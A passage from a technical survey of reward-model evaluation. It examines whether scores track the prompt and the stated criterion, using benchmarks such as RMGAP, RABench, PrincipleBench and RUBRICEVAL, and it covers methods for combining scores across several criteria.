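The last column complicates this conclusion, because it shows that the models do use the question when they have it. For three of the four, a wrong question did more harm than a missing one and wiped out the whole improvement. A likely explanation is that a worked solution repeats most of the question's numbers and quantities, so deleting the question removes little information, while a wrong question contradicts the solution. The same models might depend more on the prompt when scoring a response like "Ten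 minutes.", which repeats nothing from the question.

The result of the experiment with changed numbers is also hard to interpret as a weakness. A correct solution to the old problem is usually wrong for the new one, so a good reward model should give it a much lower score. Xu and colleagues measured only the size of the change in score.

### Splitting the score into two parts

Mao and colleagues turned the swap test into a measurement that can run during training. They write the reward as a sum,

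r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y),

where r₂ is the prompt-free part, which stays the same under every prompt, and r₁ is the prompt-related part. For two responses, let Δ(x) be the score gap under prompt x and Δ₂ the prompt-free part of that gap. The method calculates Δ(x) for the pair's own prompt and for several others, then looks for the Δ₂ that satisfies

average over x of σ(Δ(x) − Δ₂) = 1/2.

Subtracting Δ₂ leaves preferences that are evenly balanced across the prompts. Mao and colleagues derive this condition from information theory by requiring that the prompt-related preference share no information with the model's average preference between the two responses, but otherwise carry as much information as possible. The left-hand side falls as Δ₂ rises, so a program can find the solution by repeatedly halving an interval, without a second reward model.

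In the egg example, suppose the method uses only the original and reversing prompts, weighted equally. Model 1's gaps are +2.0 and −2.0, so its Δ₂ is zero and its entire gap of 2.0 under the original prompt is prompt-related. Model 2's gaps are +2.0 and +1.8, so its Δ₂ is 1.9 and only 0.1 of its gap under the original prompt is prompt-related.

A simpler method would average each response's score over many prompts, but a few extreme scores could dominate the average. Mao and colleagues imagine a response that wins by a million points under 0.1% of prompts and loses by one point under all the others. Its average lead is about 999, although it nearly always loses. In the equation above, σ limits the influence of each prompt, so Δ₂ is about −1 for this response.

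Each prompt's weight should be proportional to how likely that prompt is to have produced the two responses. Researchers can calculate this if they have access to the language model that wrote the responses. Otherwise, Mao and colleagues give the true prompt a fixed weight and divide the remaining weight equally among the other prompts, so the split depends partly on a number they choose.

#### Training on pairs that the responses don't explain

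During training, the method calculates Δ₂ for each pair as the chosen response's prompt-free score minus the rejected response's. The model learns only from pairs whose Δ₂ is below a moving threshold. Other pairs return to the pool and can be reconsidered a limited number of times.

If Δ₂ is negative, the part of the score that doesn't depend on the prompt favours the wrong response, and training on the pair either weakens that preference or teaches the model to use the prompt. If Δ₂ is large and positive, the model already ranks the pair correctly for reasons unrelated to the prompt, and more training could make it rely on those reasons more.

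Mao and colleagues tried this on a dataset in which the longer response won 80% of the time. A reward model built on Llama-3.2-1B averaged 50.6% on RewardBench after ordinary training and 55.8% with their method. In a second experiment, they took half of another dataset and added copies of its pairs with the winner reversed. Each copy's prompt ended with an instruction to make the response as long or as short as possible, whichever matched the new winner. Ordinary training gave 46.4% on this mixture and 52.0% on the original pairs alone. Their method reached 51.6%.

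The second result shows that reversal pairs can make the prompt necessary but still harm the model's general judgement, because these copies were so easy to learn from length. The new method recovered most of the loss, partly by giving priority to the original pairs. RewardBench doesn't test length instructions, so its scores don't show how well the model learned to follow them.

The gains were larger on ordinary data. With 300,000 preference pairs, the RewardBench average rose from 72% to 82% for a model built on Llama-3-8B and from 66% to 75% for a Mistral model. RRM, a rival method that adds constructed prompt-response pairs to the training data, reached 77% and 70%. The researchers also used the reward model to pick the best of 32 responses for AlpacaEval-2, a benchmark that compares chatbots' responses with a reference model's. The length-adjusted win rate was 44.7%, compared with 35.8%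 after ordinary training and 41.1% with RRM.

These benchmarks measure whether the model judges better, but it could improve by depending less on length rather than by using the prompt more. The method also treats every prompt-free preference as a prejudice, although some, such as preferring correct spelling, are reasonable for almost any prompt. Mao and colleagues warn that a real reward model may not split neatly into a sum of prompt-free and prompt-related parts, so they don't use the prompt-related part directly as the score.

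### Prompts that each make a different response right

*RMGAP*, the benchmark with the "armed robbery" prompts, applies the reversing test to 1,097 instances from chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Each instance has four responses that convey the same content in different styles. Zhou and Li set the style on scales of formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, each with five levels, and required any two responses to differ by a total of at least eight steps across the five scales. For each response, a language model then wrote a prompt that makes that response the best of the four.

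As with preference reversal pairs, a model that judges the responses alone scores 50%. For any two of the four responses, each should win under its own prompt, but the model prefers the same one both times, so it is right under exactly one of the two prompts.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar model, had the highest accuracy on pairs, at 69.97%. Because of the symmetry, accuracy equals 50% plus half the difference between the share of pairs a model reverses correctly and the share it reverses the wrong way. For the Skywork model, this difference is about 40 percentage points. If it never reversed a pair the wrong way, it adapted to the prompt for about 40% of the pairs and kept the same order for the other 60%.

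Picking the best of all four responses is harder, since one wrong comparison means failure. Qwen3-235B, a general-purpose model that ranked the four responses in one list, scored highest, at 49.27%. The much smaller Skywork model scored 49.16%, and it had the most difficulty with reasoning prompts. Zhou and Li had checked that the maths and code responses were correct, and they suggest that such responses leave less room for differences in style.

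#### Consistency under paraphrase

Each prompt also has two paraphrases. A model is consistent on a prompt if it ranks the four responses in the same order under all three wordings. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so random rankings would agree about 0.17% of the time. The Skywork model was consistent in 57.95% of cases.

A model can be consistent because it ignores the prompt, as in the egg example. *RMGAP* includes two models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Zhou and Li calculated a reward from the probabilities these models assign to a response. The two models ranked only 54.5% and 55.4% of pairs correctly, but they were about as consistent as the Skywork model.

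Qwen3-235B shows the opposite pattern. As a listwise judge, its accuracy on pairs was 69.77%, close to the best, but its consistency was only 16.34%. The consistency of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 1.64%. Zhou and Li attribute the low consistency to the difficulty of choosing among 24 possible rankings, which makes the result sensitive to small changes in the prompt. But they also shuffled the responses before each listwise call, so some of the inconsistency may come from the order of the responses. Repeating the same prompt with new shuffles would show how much.

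#### Do ties explain the results below 50%?

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored only 43.77% on pairs as a pointwise judge, and ties may be the reason. It gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10, so two responses can get the same score. If a program can't extract a score after three attempts, the response gets a 5, which can create more ties.

Suppose a share t of the comparisons are ties and the judge gets a share a of the rest right. Since a tie counts as a miss, the judge's accuracy is (1 − t) × a. If it were guessing on the untied pairs, ties in 12.5% of comparisons would be enough to lower its accuracy to 43.77%. If it got 58.23% of the untied pairs right, matching the same model's accuracy as a listwise judge, about 25% of comparisons would have to be ties. Both tie rates are plausible for a ten-point scale on which most decent responses get a 7 or an 8.

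The symmetry of the benchmark supports this explanation. Ignoring the prompt can't push a model below 50%, so a model that scored lower without ties would have to reverse its preference the wrong way on more pairs than the right way. The same language model also reached 66.81% when Zhou and Li asked it whether the response was good and used the log probability of "YES" as the score, which almost never produces exact ties. The judge prompt was also different, so ties are the likely cause, but only a count of them, which Zhou and Li don't report, could confirm it. Giving half a point for each tie would make the benchmark fairer to coarse scores. If 25% of comparisons were ties, the pointwise judge's result would rise to about 56%.

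### Reconstructing the prompt from the response

Two methods from 2026 try to make the score depend on the prompt by working backwards from the response to the prompt. If a response addresses its prompt, someone who reads only the response should be able to infer roughly what the prompt was.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this idea to train a scalar reward model in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. A language model converts the prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A network called a sparse autoencoder represents the response by a small number of active features, and a simple decoder predicts the prompt's embedding from those features. The squared error of this prediction, s, is low when the response reveals what the prompt was about.

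The researchers trained the decoder on 20,000 prompts with four responses each. Responses to the same prompt share a subject but vary in length and tone, so the decoder should learn to depend on the subject. To test this, they had a language model rewrite good responses to make them longer or more flattering. The decoder's error was lower for the original response in 87.7% of cases, compared with 79.3% for a decoder trained on one response per prompt. But when they compared responses people had chosen with ones people had rejected, the error was lower for the chosen response only 48.7% of the time, so reconstruction can't replace human preferences.

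Lu and colleagues therefore add the error to the ordinary loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) + k · (s₁ − s₂)),

where y₁ is the chosen response, y₂ the rejected one, and k sets the strength of the new term. Suppose the chosen response leads by 1.0. Without the new term, the loss is 0.31. If the chosen response also reveals the prompt better and the term is −0.5, the loss rises to 0.47, which pushes the model to widen the gap. If the chosen response reveals the prompt less well and the term is +0.5, the loss drops to 0.20 and the push is weaker. The model thus learns more from people's choices when they agree with the reconstruction.

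With Gemma-2-9B as the base, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.22% to 86.83%, slightly above RRM's 85.93%. With the 2B version, it rose from 72.46% to 74.54%, below RRM's 75.51%. A more direct test compared a long response that stays on topic with one that drifts away from the question. The ordinary 9B model scored the on-topic response higher 50.0% of the time, and the new model did so 64.2% of the time. When the reward model chose the best of eight responses, the length-adjusted win rate increased only slightly, from 48.31% to 49.94%, and the unadjusted rate didn't change.

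Accuracy on safety questions fell from 89.73% to 88.24% for the 9B model and from 83.24% to 79.05% for the 2B model. The right response to a harmful request is often a refusal, which may contain little information about the request. Lu and colleagues turn off the extra term when the chosen response has a much higher error than the rejected one, but this only partly solves the problem.

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* introduces FLIP, a method that needs no training and scores a response only by how well the instruction can be reconstructed from it. FLIP gives a language model the response alone and has it infer the instruction that most plausibly produced it. The reward is the F1 score between the inferred and the real instruction, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both.

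If the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg?", the model might infer "How long should you boil an egg?" from the three-paragraph response. The two questions have seven words each and share six, so the reward is 12/14, or 0.86. From the response "Ten minutes." it might infer "How long is the break?", which shares only two words with the prompt and gives a reward of 4/12, or 0.33. A correct answer can therefore score badly because it is short. For this reason, the researchers left out the benchmark questions with one-word answers. They also left out the safety questions where the model should refuse.

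They tested 13 language models with up to 8 billion parameters on RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the best of four responses:

| Type of question | Best ordinary judging method | FLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 27.3% | 59.6% |
| Factual accuracy | 20.0% | 27.9% |
| Precise instructions | 18.0% | 23.3% |
| Mathematics | 21.2% | 27.2% |

The paper's headline figure is an average improvement of 79.6%, but this is relative to judges that mostly did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. FLIP is clearly useful for detecting off-topic responses, but it stays close to chance on the other three types of question. Its score depends on the prompt by design, but mostly on the prompt's subject. For example, a model would infer much the same question from "Boil the egg for two hours" as from a correct answer, so FLIP would give both a similar reward.

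## Testing whether the score follows the stated criterion

A reward model can use the prompt well without scoring responses by the stated criterion. A developer can test for this by keeping the prompt and both responses fixed and changing the criterion. "Ten minutes." should score higher than the three-paragraph answer about eggs under "prefer the shorter correct answer" and lower under "prefer the answer that teaches a beginner more". If the same response scores higher both times, the criterion didn't decide the result.

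### Three measures

Take a set of preference reversal pairs in which y₁ should win under criterion c₁ and y₂ should win under c₂. A developer can then calculate:

- A₁, the share of pairs in which the model scores y₁ higher under c₁, and A₂, the share in which it scores y₂ higher under c₂.
- B, the share of pairs that the model gets right under both criteria.
- S, the share of comparisons in which the same response still wins after someone rewords the criterion without changing its meaning.

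The average of A₁ and A₂ can be misleading. Suppose a model is right on 90% of pairs under c₁ and 20% under c₂. The average is 55%, which looks like a weak ability to follow criteria. But B can't exceed the lower of the two accuracies, so the model gets at most 20% of the pairs right under both. B also can't be less than A₁ + A₂ − 1, which is 10% here. These are the two extreme cases for 100 pairs:

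| Result | Pairs if B is 10% | Pairs if B is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Right under both criteria | 10 | 20 |
| Right under c₁ only | 80 | 70 |
| Right under c₂ only | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong under both | 0 | 10 |

If a model is right about a pair under only one criterion, it picked the same response both times. This model does this for 70 to 90 of the 100 pairs, so it mostly ignores the criterion. If it ignored the criterion completely, it might score 90% under one criterion and 10% under the other, with an average of 50% and a B of zero.

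Stability under rewording is useful only alongside a high B, because a model that never uses the criterion has an S of 100%. Similarly, a model that doesn't use the prompt is perfectly stable when someone paraphrases it.

### Results on reversal pairs

The RPR test set comes closest to this design, because every pair has two criteria with opposite winners. Pitis and colleagues used it to test several models besides the ones they fine-tuned. They also tested the models on Preference Bench with two adversarial criteria. Under the negative criterion, bad responses should get high ratings. Under the nonsense criterion, responses should make no sense and ratings should be random, so a model that follows it should pick the original winner about half the time.

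| Model | RPR accuracy | Original winner, no criterion | Original winner, nonsense | Original winner, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 79.9% | 95.0% | 87.6% | 71.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 85.0% | 88.3% | 73.8% | 86.5% |
| UltraRM (13B) | 87.6% | 88.8% | 59.7% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 85.4% | 49.3% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.5% | 91.6% | 28.9% | 30.8% |
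| Fine-tuned on RPR (7B) | 98.5% | 91.3% | 54.2% | 29.3% |

RPR accuracy is an average over both criteria, but a high average puts useful limits on B, the share of pairs a model gets right under both. GPT-4 Turbo's B must be between 80.2% and 90.1%. The base version of Llama 3 8B, which was not trained to follow instructions, averaged 67.9%, so its B could be as low as 35.8%.

The results for Llama 3 8B Instruct show why one kind of test isn't enough. The model followed ordinary criteria on 85.0% of the RPR comparisons, but the negative criterion hardly changed its choices. One explanation is that a model can handle many RPR criteria by matching words, but the negative criterion names no feature to look for in the text. To follow it, the model has to judge quality as usual and then reverse the result.

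The 28.9% for Llama 3 70B Instruct under the nonsense criterion isn't random either. Under this criterion, the judge is supposed to reward nonsensical responses and also rate at random, and it can't do both. A model that rewards nonsense will tend to prefer the worse response and score below 50%. The negative criterion is the better test because it has only one sensible reading.

#### A profile as the criterion

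A criterion can also describe a person and apply to many prompts. Pitis and colleagues wrote five user profiles with the help of GPT-4 Turbo, which then relabelled the RPR test set according to what each user would prefer. Their fine-tuned model matched 80.3% of these labels on average with the profile and 52.8% without it. Without a profile, it matched 78.0% of the second user's labels but only 31.3% of the third user's, because its default preferences were nearly the opposite of that user's.

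GPT-4 Turbo could partly reconstruct a profile from a user's choices. The fine-tuned model's agreement with the labels rose to 63.7% with a profile inferred from two choices, and to 76.2% with one inferred from 32. GPT-4 Turbo had produced those labels, but it agreed with only 73.8% of them when it scored responses using the true profiles. The labels are therefore noisy, and 100% agreement isn't a realistic target.

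The difficulty with real users' choices from Chatbot Arena was finding the right criterion. Contexts that GPT-4 judged likely from the prompt and the two responses raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 could also see which response the user preferred, its contexts raised accuracy to 90.9%. Some of that gain may come from contexts that give away the answer, so 90.9% is an upper limit on the accuracy that a better guess at the user's criterion could achieve.

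### How much of RABench depends on the principle

RABench tests a wider range of principles but doesn't use reversal pairs. Yu and colleagues combined their 50 held-out principles with prompts from RewardBench, discarding that benchmark's responses and labels. They instructed ten language models from six families to follow the given principle when responding to each prompt. They then ranked the responses using the four-judge procedure described earlier.

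Two people independently checked whether each ranking reflected the principle, and the benchmark kept only the rankings that both accepted. The annotators agreed 89% of the time, with a Cohen's κ of 0.57. This statistic corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The two figures imply a chance agreement of about 74%. If both annotators were equally strict, each accepted about 85% of the rankings, and at least one rejected about a fifth of them. The check removed many bad labels, but approving a finished ranking is easier than producing one. An annotator who would have ordered two similar responses differently may still accept the ranking as reasonable.

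The final benchmark has 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs. GPT-4.1 ranked 82.5% of the pairs correctly, RewardAnything 81.9% and DeepSeek-V3 80.7%. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were also among the four judges that produced the labels, which may have helped them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another of the judges, scored only 72.8%. The scalar model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored lowest, at 63.0%, followed by GPT-4.1 Nano at 64.3%.

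The best scalar model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, scored 71.4%, about the same as Qwen3-8B, which received the principle and scored 71.3%. FsfairX's developers trained it on ordinary preferences, not to follow principles. The comparison is hard to interpret without knowing whether FsfairX also received the principle. Yu and colleagues state that they passed the principle to the other reward models in their RM-Bench test, but don't make clear whether they did so for the scalar models on RABench.

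Suppose FsfairX didn't receive it. Let s be the share of pairs that nobody can judge without the principle, and suppose the model gets half of those right by luck and a share a of the rest. Then

0.5s + a(1 − s) = 0.714.

If the model judges all the remaining pairs correctly, s is 57%. If its accuracy on them, a, is 80%, s is 29%. So at most 57% of the pairs test whether a model follows the principle, and the true share is probably well below that, because few reward models judge general quality perfectly. If FsfairX did receive the principle, its score can't support this estimate. The version of RewardAnything trained and scored without principles avoids that uncertainty, and its score of 67.4% gives an upper limit of 65%.

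The results by type of prompt suggest where the principle matters:

| Prompts | FsfairX | RewardAnything | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 82.6% | 84.4% | 1.8 points |
| Chat | 73.6% | 81.6% | 8.0 points |
| Mathematics | 66.7% | 79.6% | 12.9 points |
| Code | 64.3% | 81.9% | 17.6 points |

On safety prompts, a responsible answer probably ranks high under almost any principle. RewardAnything's scoring instructions also prohibit endorsing harmful content, and they require both perfect adherence to the principle and excellent quality for the top score. If the four labelling judges had similar instructions, their labels partly reflect overall quality, and a model can earn many points without using the principle.

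The benchmark would be much more informative if the judges also ranked each list of responses under a second, conflicting principle. The prompts and responses already exist, so only the new labels would need to be collected.

### PrincipleBench

Wang and colleagues built PrincipleBench from responses that human annotators had marked for seven faults: incorrect information, missing key information, unmet requirements, repetition, irrelevant information, awkward wording or formatting, and the wrong language. They reworded these faults as principles and kept only the labels on which all three annotators agreed. The resulting 487 pairs cover general chat, science, code and 13 natural languages, and some include up to ten earlier turns of conversation.

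The Bradley-Terry model scored 89.5% without receiving the principle, within 2.1 points of the principle-following scalar model. Two older NVIDIA scalar models scored 89.7% and 87.5%. By the same calculation as for RABench, the Bradley-Terry model's score means that at most 21% of the pairs depend on the principle. A response without repetition or errors is usually the better one even when no principle is given.

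The lead of 2.1 points is about ten pairs, which could be chance. The clearest gain was on avoiding repetition, where the principle-following model got every pair right and the Bradley-Terry model got 89.7% right. On accuracy of information, the Bradley-Terry model was slightly ahead, with 91.5% to 89.4%. This pattern makes sense if ordinary preference labels already train a model to favor accurate responses but give repetition less weight.

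Several generative models scored poorly. R3, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on rubrics, scored 67.2% overall and 41.7% on choosing the response in the right language. RM-R1, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, scored 73.9%, about the same as RewardAnything's 73.5%. All three had to choose correctly in both presentation orders, which random guessing would achieve only 25% of the time.

A stricter version of PrincipleBench would keep only the pairs in which the principle favours the response that people liked less overall. A model that ignored the principle and judged general quality instead would then score below 50%.

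### Judging one response against one criterion

Developers who use rubrics often need a verdict on a single response rather than a comparison. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests how accurately language models give such verdicts. Each of its 3,486 items has an instruction, a response and one criterion taken from the instruction, and the judging model has to decide whether the response satisfies the criterion. People wrote or checked all the criteria. The responses came from open models, so their failures are natural rather than planted by researchers.

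The labels came from a procedure with three stages:

1. Four language models judged each response against its whole checklist at once. The researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed.
2. The same four models judged each remaining criterion separately and gave reasons. If they now agreed, the item went into the easy set.
3. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the reasons for the remaining disputes and gave their own verdicts. If both agreed, the item went into the hard set, and otherwise the researchers discarded it.

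Human annotators agreed with 85.0% of the labels in a sample of 160 (κ = 0.702), so even a judge that always matched them would disagree with about 15% of the labels.

Pan and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied criteria and its accuracy on unsatisfied criteria, so a judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
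|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.8% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | not tested | 72.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | 83.0% |
| o3 | not tested | 84.8% |

The 84.8% for o3 is hard to interpret because o3 helped to decide the labels. The low scores for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 don't reflect everyday use. The four original judges disagreed on every hard item, so at least one of them is wrong each time, and the benchmark excludes all the criteria they found straightforward. A fair reading is that some widely used judges were close to guessing on disputed criteria, while the best models tested did far better. The test doesn't cover the newest models of 2026.

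During labelling, the judges disagreed about all 2,034 easy items when they scored the whole checklist together, but agreed on every one when they scored the criterion alone. Some of these changes may be due to chance or to the judges giving reasons the second time. But in a separate comparison, Pan and colleagues found that judging criteria one at a time was more accurate than judging a whole checklist, and that written reasoning also improved accuracy. Other criteria in the input can apparently interfere with judging a single criterion.

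### The halo effect

An overall impression of a response can also affect the judge's verdict on each criterion, which is called the halo effect. For example, a customer service reply that is warm and well written may get a high score for accuracy even though it states the wrong return period.

Reversal pairs show how much of a response's lead depends on the criterion. Suppose a model's overall impression gives response A a lead of 2.0 under every criterion. The first criterion adds 1.5 to this lead and the second subtracts 1.5, so the leads are 3.5 and 0.5. A wins both times, even though the model responds to the criterion. Half the sum of the two leads, 2.0, is the part that stays the same, and half their difference, 1.5, is the part that changes with the criterion. The winner changes only when the part that changes is larger than the part that stays the same. This calculation assumes the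 scores have the same scale under both criteria.

On ordinary pairs of responses, it can be hard to tell a halo effect from a correct judgement. If the judge scores one response higher on accuracy, clarity and relevance, it may have repeated its overall preference for each criterion, or the response may really be better on all three.

#### Verdicts that follow the final choice

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in generative reward models that write their own criteria. These models compare two responses on each criterion, giving a verdict of A, B or tie, and then give a final preference. Developers often train them with a reward that depends only on the final preference. A model can then choose a winner for a superficial reason, such as length, and support that choice with its verdicts on the criteria. Chen and colleagues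 call this post-hoc rationalisation. It resembles a halo effect, because the verdicts on individual criteria mirror the overall choice.

One study checked its reward models against written human feedback from the validation split of HelpSteer3. Another language model, Qwen3.5-Plus, converted the feedback into criteria and verdicts and matched them with those the reward models produced.

| Training | Final preference correct | Verdicts on matched criteria correct |
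|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 72.75% | 58.62% |
| Then rewarded for the final preference only | 74.93% | 54.28% |
| Then trained with the full method, STEP-GRM | 76.68% | 65.75% |

Rewarding only the final preference made the model better at choosing a winner but worse at judging the criteria that were supposed to justify the choice. This is consistent with the model fitting its verdicts on those criteria to its choice, but the verdicts could also have become less accurate because they no longer affected the reward.

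#### A separate judge for each criterion

STEP-GRM adds a second model, called a single-criterion probe, to check the reward model's verdicts during training. The probe receives only the prompt, both responses and one criterion. It can't copy the reward model's verdicts or final preference because it doesn't receive them. STEP-GRM trains the probe first and then freezes it, which prevents the two models from learning each other's mistakes.

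If the reward model writes m criteria, its reward for the verdicts is

R_crit = (number of verdicts that match the probe's) / m.

The total reward adds 1 for a correct final preference and up to 0.2 for the right format. Suppose A is the correct final choice, and the probe's verdicts on four criteria are A, B, tie and A. Two reward models both choose A and use the right format. One answers A on every criterion, which matches half the verdicts, and gets 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7. The other matches all four and gets 2.2. Without the probe, both would get 1.2, so training would not favour the more accurate evaluation.

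The full method also uses reference rubrics during training to teach the model which criteria to write. When the researchers kept the rubrics but removed the probe's reward, accuracy on single criteria was only 56.45%, so most of the improvement came from the probe. Without that reward, agreement with the probe fell sharply during training, while the model's final preferences kept getting more accurate.

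The probe was a model with 4 billion parameters, and training it on the task mattered more than its size. The reward model averaged 79.7% on RewardBench and RM-Bench with the trained probe, compared with 78.9% with a 32-billion-parameter probe that was not trained on the task. Forcing the trained probe to choose between A and B, without ties, reduced the average to 79.4%.

A halo effect can remain even when the criterion is isolated. The probe still receives both complete responses, so their overall quality can influence its verdict. Its training labels also came from evaluations in which a larger model judged all the criteria together and then chose a winner. If that model's verdicts on the criteria tended to favour the response it chose, the probe may have learned the same tendency. The comparison with human feedback suggests that the probe helped anyway, but about a third of the verdicts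 in that comparison were still wrong.

A developer with a conditioned reward model can apply the same idea without extra training by scoring each criterion in its own call. The developer can test whether this reduces the halo effect by comparing B on reversal pairs when each call includes one criterion and when it includes the full rubric.

### Rewording the criterion

Rewording a criterion without changing its meaning should not change the score. Roy and colleagues tested this by having a judge score the same responses with a rubric and with paraphrases of it. They calculated Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when both sets of scores put the responses in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. AgentEval, the most stable of the rubric sources they compared, had a ρ of 0.70.

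If the two sets of scores followed a joint normal distribution, a ρ of 0.70 would mean that about a quarter of randomly chosen pairs of responses changed order when the wording changed. This is a rough estimate, because real scores on a scale from 0 to 10 include ties. Many of the reversed pairs would also have had nearly equal scores under the original wording.

Some of this instability occurs even when the wording stays the same. Roy and colleagues also ran the same judge repeatedly on the same input and counted how often it changed the winner. Even with the most consistent rubric source, Auto-Rubric, the winner changed 13.9% of the time. A developer should therefore repeat the original wording as well as test paraphrases, and attribute to the rewording only the changes beyond those seen with the original.

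The problem may be more serious for a judge that makes decisions, such as a safety judge that blocks any reply scoring below 5. If a reply scores 5.2 under one wording of the safety rule and 4.8 under another, the verdict changes even though the score barely moves. A rank correlation can't show how often this would happen, because every score could fall by the same amount without changing the order. Testing a safety judge therefore requires counting changed verdicts, especially for replies close to the threshold.

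A harder test is to replace each RPR criterion with a scenario that only implies it. When Pitis and colleagues did this, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 74.8%, and Llama 3 70B Instruct's fell from 92.5% to 81.1%. Their fine-tuned model, which had trained on both criteria and scenarios, lost only 2.3 points. People had little trouble with the scenarios in the blind checks, so the scenarios usually contained enough information. The two larger models had more difficulty working out the criterion than applying it.

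Yu and colleagues list sensitivity to small changes in phrasing as an open question for RewardAnything. The 50 held-out principles test whether the model can follow a new principle, but each appears in only one wording. Adding two or three paraphrases of each would show whether a correct ranking depends on the exact words.

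## Combining scores on several criteria into one reward

A reward model that passes these tests ranks responses correctly under each criterion, but best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning need one number per response. A developer with six criteria therefore has to combine six scores into one. Adding them can go wrong because scores from a model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss have no fixed zero and no common unit.

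### Scores without a fixed zero

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so an offset b(c, x) added to every score for one criterion and prompt cancels:

[r(c, x, y₁) + b(c, x)] − [r(c, x, y₂) + b(c, x)] = r(c, x, y₁) − r(c, x, y₂).

Training therefore can't determine the offset, which may be different for every criterion and every prompt.

The offset does no harm in a weighted sum, provided the developer compares only responses to the same prompt and uses the same criteria and weights for all of them:

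Σ wₖ · [r(cₖ, x, y) + b(cₖ, x)] = Σ wₖ · r(cₖ, x, y) + Σ wₖ · b(cₖ, x).

The last sum doesn't contain y, so it changes every response's reward by the same amount and cancels when responses are compared. Best-of-N sampling and GRPO both compare responses to one prompt, so it doesn't affect them.

The offset does affect thresholds and products. If a developer rejects every reply that scores below zero on accuracy, the offset determines how many replies pass. For products, suppose letter A scores 4 on clarity and 1 on warmth, and letter B scores 2 and 3. Multiplying the scores gives 4 for A and 6 for B. Adding 10 to both warmth scores leaves the loss unchanged but changes the products to 44 and 26, so A now ranks higher.

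Comparisons across prompts fail for the same reason. A policy that averages 1.2 on cooking questions and 3.5 on legal ones isn't necessarily worse at cooking. Wang and colleagues point out that a Bradley-Terry score such as −14.5 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

### Scores without a common unit

The loss sets the size of the gaps between scores by how much raters agree. As shown earlier, the best gap is log(p / (1 − p)) when a share p of the labels favours one response. It is 0.41 for 60% agreement, 2.94 for 95% and 4.60 for 99%. If the labels are unanimous, no finite gap is best, and the gap keeps growing as long as training continues.

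Suppose condolence letter A has no spelling mistakes, while letter B has several but is more tactful. The model gives A a lead of 3.0 on spelling and −0.4 on tact, which means about 95% of raters would choose A for its spelling and 60% would choose B for its tact. With equal weights, A wins by 2.6. Tact would need 7.5 times the weight of spelling to produce a tie.

A developer can divide each gap by the typical size of a gap on that criterion. If this is 3.0 for spelling and 0.2 for tact, the result changes:

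| | Spelling | Tact | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gap (A minus B) | +3.0 | −0.4 | +2.6 |
| Typical size of a gap | 3.0 | 0.2 | |
| Rescaled gap | +1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

B now wins because its lead in tact is unusually large for that criterion. Whether this is an improvement depends on why gaps in tact are usually small. If most letters are about equally tactful, a lead of 0.4 is informative. But if the raters had no shared idea of tact, the gaps are mostly noise, and dividing by 0.2 makes the noise five times larger.

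### Putting the scores on one scale

One remedy is to train on yes-or-no labels for single responses, as Wang and colleagues did with the principles they extracted from raters' comments. This removes the free offset, because adding 2 to every score would lower the loss on responses labelled "yes" but raise it on those labelled "no". Training therefore sets zero as the score at which both answers are equally likely. They chose yes-or-no labels over a five-point scale because people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, and the line between "concise" and "very concise" is even harder to draw. Raters can apply different standards of concision to a text message and a legal memo, so scores for different prompts may still not be fully comparable.

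Their reward, log P(Yes) − log P(No), has no upper limit, so one very confident verdict can still outweigh several others. Applying the sigmoid σ turns the reward into a probability but makes large rewards nearly equal, so 5 and 15 become 0.993 and almost exactly 1. The probability also measures how sure the model is that a response meets the criterion, not how well the response meets it.

Defined score levels give both ends of the scale a meaning. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, use "yes", "part" and "no", worth 1, 0.5 and 0. According to Shan and Shao, yes-or-no checks are easy to add up but coarse, while descriptions of several levels separate responses more finely. The designer has to choose a value for each middle level, and with "part" worth 0.5, two partly met criteria count as much as one fully met criterion of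 the same weight.

A developer can also standardise the scores on each criterion within a group of responses, by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes the offset and the difference in scale without any labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that a measure of text similarity can score a response with one mistake and a response with ten mistakes both above 0.9, so without rescaling the criterion barely affects the ranking. It also warns that rescaling alone can give full credit to the best response in a group where every response fails an essential criterion.

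#### Equal influence can make the ranking worse

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, tested what happens when every criterion has the same influence. They write a judge's score on criterion k as

score = aₖ + Δₖ · Y + noise,

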